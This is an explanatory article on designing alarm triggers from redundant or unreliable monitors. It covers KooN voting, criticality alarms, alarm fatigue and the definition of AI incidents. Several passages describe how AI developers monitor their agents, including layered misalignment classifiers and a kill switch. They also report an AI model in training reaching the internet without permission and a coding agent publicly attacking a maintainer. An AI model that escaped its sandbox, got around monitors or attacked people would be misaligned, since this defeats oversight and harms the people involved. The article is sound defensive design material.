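# How to design the trigger of an incident alarm when its monitors are redundant or unreliable

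## What an incident alarm is and what its trigger decides

An incident alarm watches for signs of one kind of harmful event and, when they appear, starts a response such as evacuating a building, shutting down a plant or waking the engineer on duty. All incident alarms have the same parts. *Monitors*, which may be sensors, programs, AI models or people, look for the signs. Each monitor has a *set point*, the reading at which it votes for an alarm. The *trigger* is the rule that determines whether the votes raise the alarm, and the *response* is what people or machines do after it is raised.

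Operators of nuclear reactors, refineries and chemical plants use such alarms to shut down equipment. Hospitals, airlines, and earthquake and missile warning centres have their own. AI developers now run them on their own agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that page the company's safety, security and research teams when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet without permission. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Another developer, Anthropic, sells customers a version that automatically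 flags suspicious activity for their own security teams, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

### A room with two smoke detectors

A server room might have a smoke detector at each end of the ceiling, both wired to a control panel. If there were only one detector, the panel would sound the alarm whenever it signaled smoke. Because there are two, the installer has to decide what the panel does when only one signals smoke. The installer can let either detector sound the alarm, which is a *single trigger*, or require both, which is a *concurrent trigger*.

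Fire engineers have long used the second arrangement, which they call coincidence detection or "double knock". Ajax Systems' *How to configure coincidence detection in EN54 Line systems* describes one manufacturer's panel. The panel sends the evacuation signal and the message to the monitoring station only if a second device in the same zone confirms the first detector's alarm within a set time, the *coincidence window*. If the window is too short, the panel can treat two detections of one slow fire as unrelated and not sound the alarm.

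The panel can fail to sound during a fire, which is a *miss*, or sound when there is no fire, which is a *false alarm*. An invented record of the room shows how the trigger shifts the balance between the two. Over some years, ten fires start there. The detector by the door fails to detect one of them, and the detector at the far end fails to detect a different one. In the same period, drilling dust and stray vapour make the door detector vote wrongly six times and the far detector five times. On two of those occasions, dust fills the whole room and both detectors vote wrongly together.

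If either detector can sound the alarm, the room has no misses and nine false alarms. If both must agree, it has two misses and two false alarms. The door detector alone would give one miss and six false alarms.

Changing the trigger from "either detector" to "both detectors" can only remove alarms, whatever the numbers, because at least one detector votes whenever both do. Some of the removed alarms are false, which is the benefit, but any true ones become misses. The value of the change depends on how often a real fire sets off only one detector, compared with how often dust does. Requiring both would add no misses if every real fire reached both detectors in time, but it would remove no false alarms if dust always reached both.

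Requiring detectors to agree also delays the alarm, because a single trigger sounds when the quicker detector responds, while a concurrent trigger sounds only when the slower one does. CPSC, the US consumer product safety agency, notes that changes in construction and furnishing have made house fires grow much faster, leaving people less time to get out. An alarm that doesn't sound until smoke has crossed the room may be too late to help the people inside, which for them amounts to a missed alarm.

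A miss is not always the worse error, so a signal from either detector alone should not always trigger the alarm. Eurofyre's *Using ASD for Coincidence & Redundancy Detection*, a vendor's guide to detectors that draw air in through pipes, says that installers generally use double knock, which requires two detections, where the alarm also releases sprinklers or a suppression system. An unwanted discharge is expensive and leaves the room unprotected until someone restores the system. False alarms can also lead to misses. CPSC reports that most smoke alarm activations happen without a fire, and occupants sometimes disable the unit, which then can't warn them of a real one. A trigger that would miss very few fires in a working alarm can therefore lead to misses later if its false alarms prompt people to disable it.

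All this assumes the set points stay fixed. A designer who requires agreement can also make each detector more sensitive. The pair then catches some of the fires it would otherwise miss, but each detector casts more false votes, which the designer relies on the other detector to filter out. Eurofyre points out that installers can adjust the alarm thresholds of its detectors and so run double knock at any class of sensitivity. Whether the pair then misses fewer fires and raises fewer false alarms than a single detector depends on how rarely the false votes coincide.

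OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring that uses the same idea. Classifiers that need little compute scan an agent's internal activity first, and a reviewing AI model looks at what they flag. Activity on this route is escalated only if both find a problem, so this is a concurrent trigger with the votes taken in turn, and the reviewer doesn't see what the classifiers let through. OpenAI therefore set the classifiers to catch as much as possible and accepted some false alarms, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports. To check what the classifiers miss, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to further review.

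### The notation for voting rules

Engineers write these triggers as *K-out-of-N*, or KooN, which means the alarm sounds when at least K of the N monitors signal an incident. The trigger for a single detector is 1oo1. The server room's trigger is 1oo2 if either detector is enough and 2oo2 if both are needed. With a third detector, a trigger that needs any two is 2oo3.

A detector can fail by going dead and never signaling a fire, or by getting stuck and signaling one when there is none. How each failure affects the alarm depends on the trigger rule.

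| Rule | The alarm sounds when | Dead monitors it can have and still catch the event | Stuck votes it can take without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | the only monitor votes | 0 | 0 |
| 1oo2 | either monitor votes | 1 | 0 |
| 2oo2 | both monitors vote | 0 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | any two of three vote | 1 | 1 |

A K-out-of-N (KooN) alarm can still trigger when up to N − K monitors fail silently, and up to K − 1 false votes won't trigger it. Two monitors can tolerate either one silent failure or one false vote, but tolerating both requires a third monitor.

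Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a consultancy's paper on the automatic shutdown systems of process plants, gives illustrative figures for the four rules. In its example, a single device has a 3.3% chance of failing on a *demand*, an occasion when the event happens and the plant needs the alarm. Under 1oo2 that chance drops to 0.14%, but false shutdowns double because either device can cause one. Under 2oo2 the same two devices have a 6.6% chance of a miss, double that of the single device and almost fifty times the 1oo2 figure. This rule also cuts false shutdowns to less than a thousandth of the single device's rate.

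The 2oo3 rule has a miss rate of 0.43% and a false shutdown rate roughly a five-hundredth of the single device's. Each rate is three times that of whichever two-device rule does better on that measure, because three devices form three pairs and a fault in both devices of any pair defeats the rule. Kenexis calls 2oo3 the most costly and complex of the four rules, but says it is popular where a plant needs high safety and cannot tolerate the false shutdowns of 1oo2.

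These figures make agreement look somewhat better than it is. The 1oo2 result is close to the square of the single device's 3.3%, which is roughly what two devices give when they break independently. The tiny rate of false shutdowns under 2oo2 also assumes that someone repairs a stuck device before the other one sticks. Both figures count only broken devices, but the dust that fills the server room sets off two working detectors, and more frequent repairs would not prevent that.

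### Two meanings of "redundant"

People call the second detector "redundant" under either rule, whether it is a spare that can trigger the alarm alone if the other detector is dead or a second detector that must agree before the alarm sounds. A buyer who asks for redundancy usually wants the spare. If the panel is set to 2oo2, both detectors must agree, and the alarm is more likely to miss a fire than it was with one detector.

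Definitions of redundancy differ. Iddir (2024), in a reference article for engineers, defines it as having more than one means of performing a required function and applies the word to the whole KooN family. Risknowlogy's *Redundancy, HFT, and Voting in Safety Systems*, a consultancy's explainer, denies that 2oo2 has any redundancy. Its example is a pipe with two valves in a row. Either valve can stop the flow, so the pipe can still be shut if one sticks open. But both valves must open to start the flow, so one stuck shut defeats that function. The second valve is therefore redundant only when the job is to stop the flow, and a buyer can't tell whether a system is redundant just by counting its components.

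Risknowlogy measures how many dangerous failures a design can take and still work. That measure covers misses, and Risknowlogy is right that a 2oo2 pair has no spare against them. But the pair does have a spare against false alarms, because the second voter keeps the alarm quiet when its partner wrongly votes to sound it.

The fire trade avoids confusing redundancy with agreement between detectors by giving each its own term. Eurofyre uses "redundancy detection" to mean that protection continues when one detector malfunctions or is removed, and "coincidence detection" to mean that two signals must agree. Its guide lists both as advantages of installing two independent systems with separate pipework in the same room, which doubles the cost of supply and installation. The same equipment can provide either, and the panel setting determines which is in effect.

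Cross-zoning, a related practice, carries the same risk. Security Sales & Integration's *False Alarm Fighting* describes it as using two smoke detectors where one would usually suffice, which halves the floor area each can cover. NIST, the US standards institute, included it among the remedies in a study of false alarms in hospitals. An installer could avoid buying the extra detectors by taking two already spaced to cover a room between them and requiring both to detect smoke. A fire under one detector then won't set off the alarm until its smoke reaches the other.

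### Silent failures and noisy ones

Design partly determines whether a broken monitor goes dead or gets stuck voting. Kenexis describes the usual shutdown circuit in process plants, in which a current flows while all is well and the plant shuts down when the current stops. Two switches in series make a 1oo2 trigger, because either can break the circuit. Two in parallel make a 2oo2 trigger, because the current keeps flowing until both open. A snapped wire or a lost power supply stops the current and shuts down the plant. If a switch's contacts weld closed, it can never vote again, and nothing happens to show the fault.

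The industry calls the noisy failure "safe" and the silent one "dangerous". A "safe" failure can still cause an unneeded shutdown, but somebody notices it. A silent failure is a *latent fault*, which stays hidden until a test or a demand. If the demand comes first, the alarm may miss it.

OpenAI has applied the same principle to the system it uses to stop models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also stops output if the system itself goes down. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every request to run a model has to pass a check with Control Room, and that all requests are refused when the service is unavailable. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt research even when no model is misbehaving.

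A failed detector can change an alarm's effective trigger, and the result depends on both the direction of the failure and the original trigger. Under 1oo2, a dead detector leaves the room with one working detector. Under 2oo2, it leaves the room with no alarm at all. A detector stuck on "fire" sounds a 1oo2 alarm at once. Under 2oo2, it lets the other detector trigger the alarm alone, and nobody learns of the fault unless the panel displays the single vote. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* shows that when one unit in a 2oo3 system fails towards shutdown, the other two work as 1oo2, and when it fails the other way, they work as 2oo2.

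### What the designer has to settle

Deciding how to combine the monitors involves more than choosing a voting rule, because the figures showing a benefit from a second or third monitor hold only if the monitors do not fail together. In some of the cheaper arrangements in Eurofyre's guide, two detectors share a fan, so both lose their air supply when it stops.

An incident can disable the monitors meant to detect it. In a 2oo2 (two-out-of-two) alarm, which sounds only when both detectors signal a fire, the alarm will fail if the fire burns through one detector's cable before the second signal arrives. Ordinary failure rates do not capture this, since the detector worked until the fire began.

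The designer has to defend the choice of trigger both to people who slept through a fire the alarm missed and to people who were evacuated for nine false alarms in a year. That defence needs evidence of how often each error will happen, how much harm it will do and to whom, in a form that someone who did not design the alarm can check.

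## Define the event the alarm must catch and the cost of each error

A designer can count misses only after deciding which events the alarm must catch. If a plug smoulders in the server room and the alarm stays silent, that is a miss only if a smouldering plug counts as a fire. The definition needs a lower limit, because every detector misses events that are small enough.

### The smallest accident a criticality alarm must catch

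Plants that process uranium or plutonium have an unusually exact definition of the event their alarms must catch. When too much fissile material collects in one place, it can start a self-sustaining chain reaction, called a *criticality accident*, which gives off neutrons and gamma rays. Anyone nearby can receive a fatal dose, so the alarm tells people to leave or take cover. The American Nuclear Society's *Criticality Accident Alarm System* (1997), an edition of the US standard ANSI/ANS-8.3, defines the *minimum accident of concern* as the smallest accident, in fission yield and dose rate, that the system must detect.

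For work areas with little shielding, designers may assume that this accident delivers 20 rad at 2 metres from the material within 60 seconds. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation dose, and the 1997 edition defines 12 rad or more as excessive. The system must activate the alarm signal within half a second. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-8.3-1986* (1996) explains that the half second starts when the radiation reaches the detector. According to the same clarification, the standard states one of its dose limits for free air and not for the human body because harm to a body depends on the person's age and the organ exposed, while the dose in air is a physical quantity with one clear meaning.

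A user asked whether this definition allowed an alarm that adds up the dose to wait until the total reached 20 rad. The American Nuclear Society said no in *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-8.3-1979* (1981). An operator standing 2 metres away would receive about 1 rad if the alarm sounded promptly, but slightly more than 20 if it took a minute. The alarm therefore has to respond as soon as the dose rate reaches the equivalent of 20 rad a minute at 2 metres.

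That rate determines the set point once the designer knows where the detector will hang. In open air, radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector d metres away receives

20 × (2/d)² rad a minute.

The minimum accident produces 0.2 rad a minute at 20 metres and 0.05 at 40 metres, so a detector set at 0.2 can cover a radius of 20 metres, and one set at 0.05 can cover 40 metres. Halving the set point doubles the floor area that one detector covers. Other radiation sources in the building limit how low the set point can go. Under the international standard (ISO, 1987), designers should set it high enough to make alarms from those sources unlikely and low enough to detect the minimum accident.

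Walls and equipment absorb radiation, so this formula is not enough for a real plant. *Guide to Performing Computational Analysis of Criticality Accident Alarm Systems* (Miller and Peplow, 2013) shows how to calculate the minimum accident, a detector's response and the area the detector covers. ANSI/ANS-8.3 allows either reliable single detectors or a concurrent trigger, which covers only the places where enough detectors overlap. To find those places, *Methods for Detector Placement and Analysis of Criticality Accident Alarm Systems* recommends drawing a yes/no map of each detector's coverage and combining the maps. The US licensing rule (eCFR) requires two detectors to cover every area.

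### When the definition leaves out a dangerous accident

A detector can meet such a definition and still stay silent while people receive a lethal dose. *Criticality Accident Alarm System* (1991), a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an experiment in which operators ran an assembly of uranyl fluoride, a uranium compound, to simulate an accident. The dose at 2 metres exceeded 500 rad, enough to kill many of those exposed. The dose rate never exceeded 20 rad a minute, so an alarm set exactly at the standard's threshold might not have sounded.

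At that rate, 500 rad takes at least 25 minutes to build up. People would have had plenty of time to walk away if an alarm had sounded. A lower set point or a detector placed closer than its maximum range might have caught the accident. A designer could also add a second criterion that sounds the alarm when the total dose over several minutes passes a limit. The 1981 reply rejected a dose total as a slower substitute for the dose rate, but that objection doesn't rule out using both.

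The Los Alamos paper concludes that the minimum accident of concern may be the wrong event for the alarm to catch. It also argues that no alarm would have prevented any of the five major accidents in chemical operations, and that nobody can be certain alarms alone reduced people's exposure afterwards. *ANSI/ANS-8.3-1986*, a summary of the standard, claims instead that alarms saved lives in two of the eight known accidents at processing plants. The point about prevention is weak, since these alarms exist to get people away after a reaction has started. The doubt about exposure is harder to answer with eight accidents, because some people may have left for other reasons.

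In the current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Criticality Accident Alarm System* (2022), designers now start from a *minimum accident for system design*, according to ANSI, the US standards body. They should base this accident on the plant's actual operations or on a credible upset such as a burst tank or a leak of fissile solution. The standard's scope has also changed from doses it called unacceptable to doses immediately dangerous to life and health.

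This partly answers the Los Alamos criticism, because a plant where a slow accident is credible should now design for one. ANSI's summary gives no universal dose, although the federal licensing rule still uses 20 rads. A designer replacing an old system should check the 20-rad figure against the accidents that could happen in the building.

The cautious assumption also depends on the task. *Incorporating realistic conservatism into criticality alarm placement and emergency response*, a paper from the US nuclear regulator, notes that past accidents varied widely and that their consequences are very hard to predict. A cautious designer assumes a small accident behind heavy shielding when placing detectors, because that is the hardest to detect, but a large accident when planning the evacuation. Using one "worst case" for both would leave either the detectors or the evacuation plan inadequate.

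### When an alarm is worth raising

Lowering the set point catches smaller accidents but also produces more false alarms. The 1997 edition warns that people can get hurt when a false alarm suddenly interrupts work and sends them out of the building. The American Nuclear Society (2012) went further in reply to a query: those hazards could outweigh the risk of a criticality accident, so a plant may be justified in having no alarm. Comparing the two risks takes three quantities:

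- p, the probability that the event is happening, before anyone looks at the monitors
- C_FA, the cost of a false alarm
- C_M, the cost of a miss

Suppose a monitor gives a reading, x. Raising the alarm costs C_FA if the event is not happening, and staying silent costs C_M if it is. The alarm is worth raising when the expected cost of silence is greater:

C_M × P(event | x) > C_FA × P(no event | x)

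P(event | x) means the probability of the event given the reading. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds as

P(event | x) / P(no event | x) = L × p / (1 − p)

L is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how likely the reading is during the event with how likely it is at other times. Putting the second line into the first gives the decision rule:

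L > C_FA(1 − p) / (C_M p)

The alarm should require stronger evidence when the event is rarer, and it can accept weaker evidence when a miss does more harm relative to a false alarm. The cost of a miss, C_M, should include only the harm that the alarm could have prevented. For example, an evacuation alarm has little value if nobody could escape in time, however severe the event is.

In a hypothetical example, the event happens on one day in 1,000, so p is 0.001. The monitor votes on 90% of the days when the event happens and on 1% of the days when it does not. Over 100,000 days there are 100 events, of which the monitor catches 90 and misses 10. It also votes on 999 of the 99,900 ordinary days, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

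The decision rule may favour an alarm even if it is wrong eleven times out of twelve. The likelihood ratio of a vote is 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the right-hand side of the rule is 999 × C_FA/C_M, so raising the alarm makes sense whenever a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 250 false alarms, having no alarm does as much harm over the whole period as 25,000 false alarms. Acting on every vote leads to 999 false alarms and ten misses, which together do as much harm as about 3,500 false alarms.

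If a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the same monitor does more harm than good. The designer then needs stronger evidence before sounding the alarm.

Reducing false votes raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few events the monitor misses. Catching every event would raise that share only from 8% to 9%, while voting falsely on 0.1% of ordinary days instead of 1% would raise it to 47%. Requiring several monitors to agree changes both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

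The least certain number is usually p, because rare events leave few records. If the true value in this example were 0.0001, a miss would have to cost more than 111 times as much as a false alarm to justify the alarm. A designer who cannot estimate p within a factor of ten should check whether the decision changes across the plausible values of p.

### How false alarms cause misses

The calculation counts the harm from each false alarm separately, as if it ended when everyone went back to work. It leaves out how repeated false alarms change the way people respond to later ones.

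In April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told an investigation by the US Coast Guard and the offshore regulator that someone had set the general alarm to "inhibited". The detectors still sent signals to the control panel but could not automatically sound the alarm across the rig. Williams said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice, because repeated false alarms make a rig less safe.

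In both accounts, the setting changed the alarm from automatic to one that also needed a person on the bridge to act. This prevented false alarms at night but added a way to miss a real emergency. Williams's testimony does not establish how many of the eleven people who died would have been saved by an automatic alarm.

Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five intensive care units at one US hospital for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. The study did not show whether the noise changed what staff did.

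In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed how quickly each one responded to alarms while outside the patient's room. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so part of the delay may come from busy shifts, which produce more alarms and also leave nurses less time to answer them.

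A designer can account for this effect by multiplying the monitor's detection rate by the share of alarms that people act on. In the invented example, the monitor catches 90 of 100 events. If staff act on only 60% of its alarms, they respond to 54 events, and unanswered events rise from 10 to 46. The monitor still passes its tests because its detection rate has not changed.

### Defining an AI incident

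With AI incidents, designers have to decide what to count before they can estimate any of these rates. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, then tried it on ten cases. The eight criteria run in order:

1. **Cause:** did AI contribute to the incident?
2. **Scope:** do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
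3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern:** does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. **Harm:** what kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
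7. **Irreversibility:** will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share?

The outcome is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". "Alert" means that countries should share information or offer support without a full international response.

Five of the ten cases reached "escalate": a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that seeded AI training data with disinformation. Two reached "alert": an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

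The criteria excluded the other three cases. One was a military targeting system, which was out of scope. Another was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria ruled this case out because AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. That may suit an international register of harms caused by AI, but a company designing its own alarm might well want to include threats its systems can detect, whatever their cause.

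### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that make rules miss incidents. One is requiring proof of harm before the rule applies. A developer may see that someone has copied a model's weights but never learn what the thief does with them, because any harm happens outside the developer's systems. By the time someone else confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

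Waiting improves the evidence but reduces the harm that an alarm can still prevent. The nuclear committee faced this tradeoff in 1981 and refused to let an alarm wait until the dose reached the full 20 rad. Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before harm under three conditions: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

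Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, mostly wait for harm. The legal definitions quoted by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, largely support this:

| Law | What counts | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
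| EU AI Act | Breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | The breach itself is enough |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| SB 53 | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

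Gomez and colleagues include property damage in the clause on model weights, while the text that Sidhu and colleagues quote mentions only death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues also describe SB 53's thresholds as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but those figures define a catastrophic risk. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control have no such minimum, so a single injury can be enough. Neither difference affects the main argument, because both clauses still require someone to get hurt first.

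These laws also set deadlines for reporting to the authorities. The EU allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An alarm has to be much faster because it is meant to stop an incident in progress, so a developer that copied either definition into its alarm would be using a rule written for reporting.

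### Counting small incidents together

Another of the four patterns is judging each incident separately. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that each image might score 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, below the 4 that triggers escalation, while millions together would reach 4 or 5. Similarly, no single minute of the slow accident at Los Alamos was bad enough to sound the alarm.

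They propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set time window, then scoring the group. The EU's rules for financial firms already require this for computer failures. The designer has to choose what counts as a shared cause and how long the window should be. A window that is too short splits one problem into several that look harmless, while one that is too long can combine unrelated events and cause a false alarm.

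The test also exposed a problem with the scoring. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping let the deepfake and psychological harm cases reach the severity needed for escalation, but that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add categories together. The two "escalate" results therefore seem to rest partly on the assessors' judgement, and another team using the same scale could have reached "alert".

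### Events that cannot be measured or never end

Some legal definitions are hard to turn into a set point. A monitor cannot check for "serious harm to a person's health" until someone decides what it should measure and how much is serious. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in the EU's financial rules, which use thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Two people can measure these quantities and agree on them, as they can with the dose in free air.

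Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Depending on whether their presence counts as an incident, the alarm would either sound constantly or never sound.

For harms like these, Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the usual level of harm and sounding the alarm when harm rises suddenly, keeps rising or crosses a fixed limit. The fixed limit is important because an alarm that responds only to change won't sound for harm that was already there when measurement began, however high its level, and may miss a rise so slow that the baseline rises with it.

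The study is more useful for finding gaps in definitions than for measuring how well they work. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases and applied their own criteria to them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some differently. They included no sample of ordinary, harmless events, so a developer could not use the results to calculate a false-alarm rate or the share of its alarms that would be real.

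### Writing down how much error is acceptable

To get those figures, a developer has to record what its own monitors do. Sidhu and colleagues recommend setting limits for false positives and false negatives in advance, then counting both. They also recommend recalibrating monitors on a schedule, perhaps monthly or quarterly, and after any major change such as a model update. A system can merge duplicate alerts and put urgent ones first to keep the number manageable, but it must never hide high-severity alerts or new kinds of anomaly. Auditors must be able to see why it suppressed any alert.

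A limit on false alarms should include the number of false alerts people will receive, as well as a percentage. If a monitor checks a million agent actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 1,000 false alerts daily. A team that can review only 50 alerts a day needs a twentieth of that false-alarm rate, or another check before the alerts reach a person.

Misses are harder to count because a monitor produces no alert for the events it misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that counted only its monitors' alerts would have left those incidents out of its miss rate. It also needs reports from users and staff, and has to check each report against the monitors' records to see whether any monitor voted for an alarm.

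## Choose how many monitors must agree

A designer who has counted each monitor's misses and false votes can calculate how often any voting rule would miss the event or raise a false alarm. The calculation and all the formulas and examples based on it assume that the monitors are independent, although real monitors often share causes of error. Independence means that when the event happens, a monitor's chance of missing it doesn't depend on what the others do, and that on an ordinary day one false vote doesn't make another more likely.

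### Counting the votes

Suppose each of N monitors misses the event with probability m and casts a false vote on an ordinary day with probability f. If each monitor votes with probability q, the binomial formula gives the probability that exactly i of them vote:

C(N, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i monitors from N, so C(3, 2) is 3. When the event happens, q equals 1 − m. A KooN alarm misses the event if fewer than K monitors vote, so the miss probability is the sum of the formula's values for i from 0 to K − 1. On an ordinary day, q equals f, and the false-alarm probability is the sum of the values for i from K to N.

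The monitor in the earlier hypothetical example caught 90% of events and voted on 1% of ordinary days, so m is 0.1 and f is 0.01. Three such monitors under 2oo3 miss an event if none of them votes, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or if only one votes, which has probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027. The total is 0.028. They raise a false alarm on an ordinary day if exactly two vote (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297) or all three do (0.01³ = 0.000001), for a total of about 0.0003.

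The last column of the table assumes, as before, that the event happens on one day in 1,000.

| Rule | Probability of a miss | Probability of a false alarm, per ordinary day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 1oo2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 5% |
| 2oo2 | 0.19 | 0.0001 | 89% |
| 2oo3 | 0.028 | 0.0003 | 77% |
| 2oo4 | 0.0037 | 0.0006 | 63% |

With two monitors, each rule reduces one error and roughly doubles the other, while the 2oo3 rule reduces both. Over 100,000 days with 100 events, the single monitor misses 10 events and raises 999 false alarms, while three monitors under 2oo3 miss about 3 and raise about 30. Adding a fourth monitor under 2oo4 reduces the misses to below one but doubles the false alarms to about 59.

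By itself, the share of alarms that are real is a poor basis for choosing the rule, because it is highest under 2oo2, which misses 19 of the 100 events.

A majority rule catches more events than a single monitor only if each monitor catches more than half of them. If each one catches 40%, 2oo3 catches about 35%, because at least two monitors must catch the same event.

### Devices that break between tests

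The process industry has its own versions of these formulas, which cover broken devices rather than mistaken ones. A latent fault stays in place until the next test, so the chance of a miss depends on how often someone tests the device. Engineers call the average chance of a miss the *probability of failure on demand*, and they call a shutdown without cause a *spurious trip*. The formulas use four quantities:

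- λ, the rate at which one device develops latent faults that stop it voting
- T, the time between tests, each of which finds any latent fault
- s, the rate at which one device gets stuck voting for a shutdown
- D, the average time that a stuck device stays stuck before someone restores it

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives general formulas for any KooN rule. Without their terms for shared causes, they reduce to these:

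| Rule | Average probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λT/2 | s |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 | 2s |
| 2oo2 | λT | 2s²D |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² | 6s²D |
| 2oo4 | (λT)³ | 12s²D |

All of them are approximations that hold when λT and sD are much smaller than 1. The first column is a probability, and the second is a rate, such as trips per year.

A device that passed its test at time zero has a probability of about λt of having failed by time t. This probability rises from zero to λT just before the next test, so it averages λT/2. A 2oo2 alarm fails if either device has failed, which doubles the average to λT.

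For 1oo2, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, follow the failures in order. Either device can fail first, at a combined rate of 2λ. It then stays dead for T/2 on average, and the other device fails during that time with probability λT/2. Once both are dead, they stay dead for T/3 on average until the test. Multiplying the three terms gives

2λ × λT/2 × T/3 = (λT)²/3

Three devices contain three pairs, so 2oo3 fails three times as often.

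When two devices are tested at the same time, the average probability that both are dead is higher than (λT)²/4, the square of the single device's λT/2. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, an industry group's guide, attributes the difference to the shared timing, which makes both devices most likely to be dead just before the test. This is why the 0.14% for 1oo2 in Kenexis's illustrative figures is about a third higher than the square of the single device's 3.3%. Testing one device halfway between the other's tests would cut the average to 5(λT)²/24, more than a third below the figure for simultaneous tests.

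Neglected testing affects redundant alarms more than single devices. In these formulas, doubling T doubles the misses of a single device but quadruples those of 1oo2 and 2oo3. Errors in λ have the same effect. The 61508 Association warns that failure rates for similar components can differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. If the true rate is three times the assumed one, a 1oo2 alarm misses nine times as many demands as the designer calculated.

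Spurious trips get less attention than misses. Ye points out that the international standard for process plants requires engineers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate, but that neither it nor its parent standard gives a formula for calculating one. Each spurious trip reduces production and trust, and leads to a restart, which gives people another chance to make a mistake.

Ye derives the spurious trip rates from the number of devices that must not get stuck. A KooN alarm trips spuriously when K devices get stuck, so avoiding a trip requires at least N − K + 1 devices that aren't stuck. A 2oo4 alarm needs any two working devices to detect an event, but it needs three that aren't stuck to avoid a spurious trip. According to Ye, a technical report from ISA, the automation engineers' society, gives a wrong formula for 2oo4 because it doesn't account for this.

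Because of the factor D, the low trip rates under 2oo2 and 2oo3 depend on prompt repair. If Kenexis's trip rates are per hour, they correspond to a repair time of about 72 hours. A plant that left a stuck device unrepaired for a month would have about ten times as many spurious trips under 2oo2 or 2oo3 as Kenexis calculates.

### Choose the set points together with the rule

The binomial table uses the same set points for every rule, so the 1oo2 alarm raises about 200 times as many false alarms as the 2oo2 alarm. To compare the rules fairly, a designer can fix the whole system's false-alarm rate and adjust the set points for each rule to meet it.

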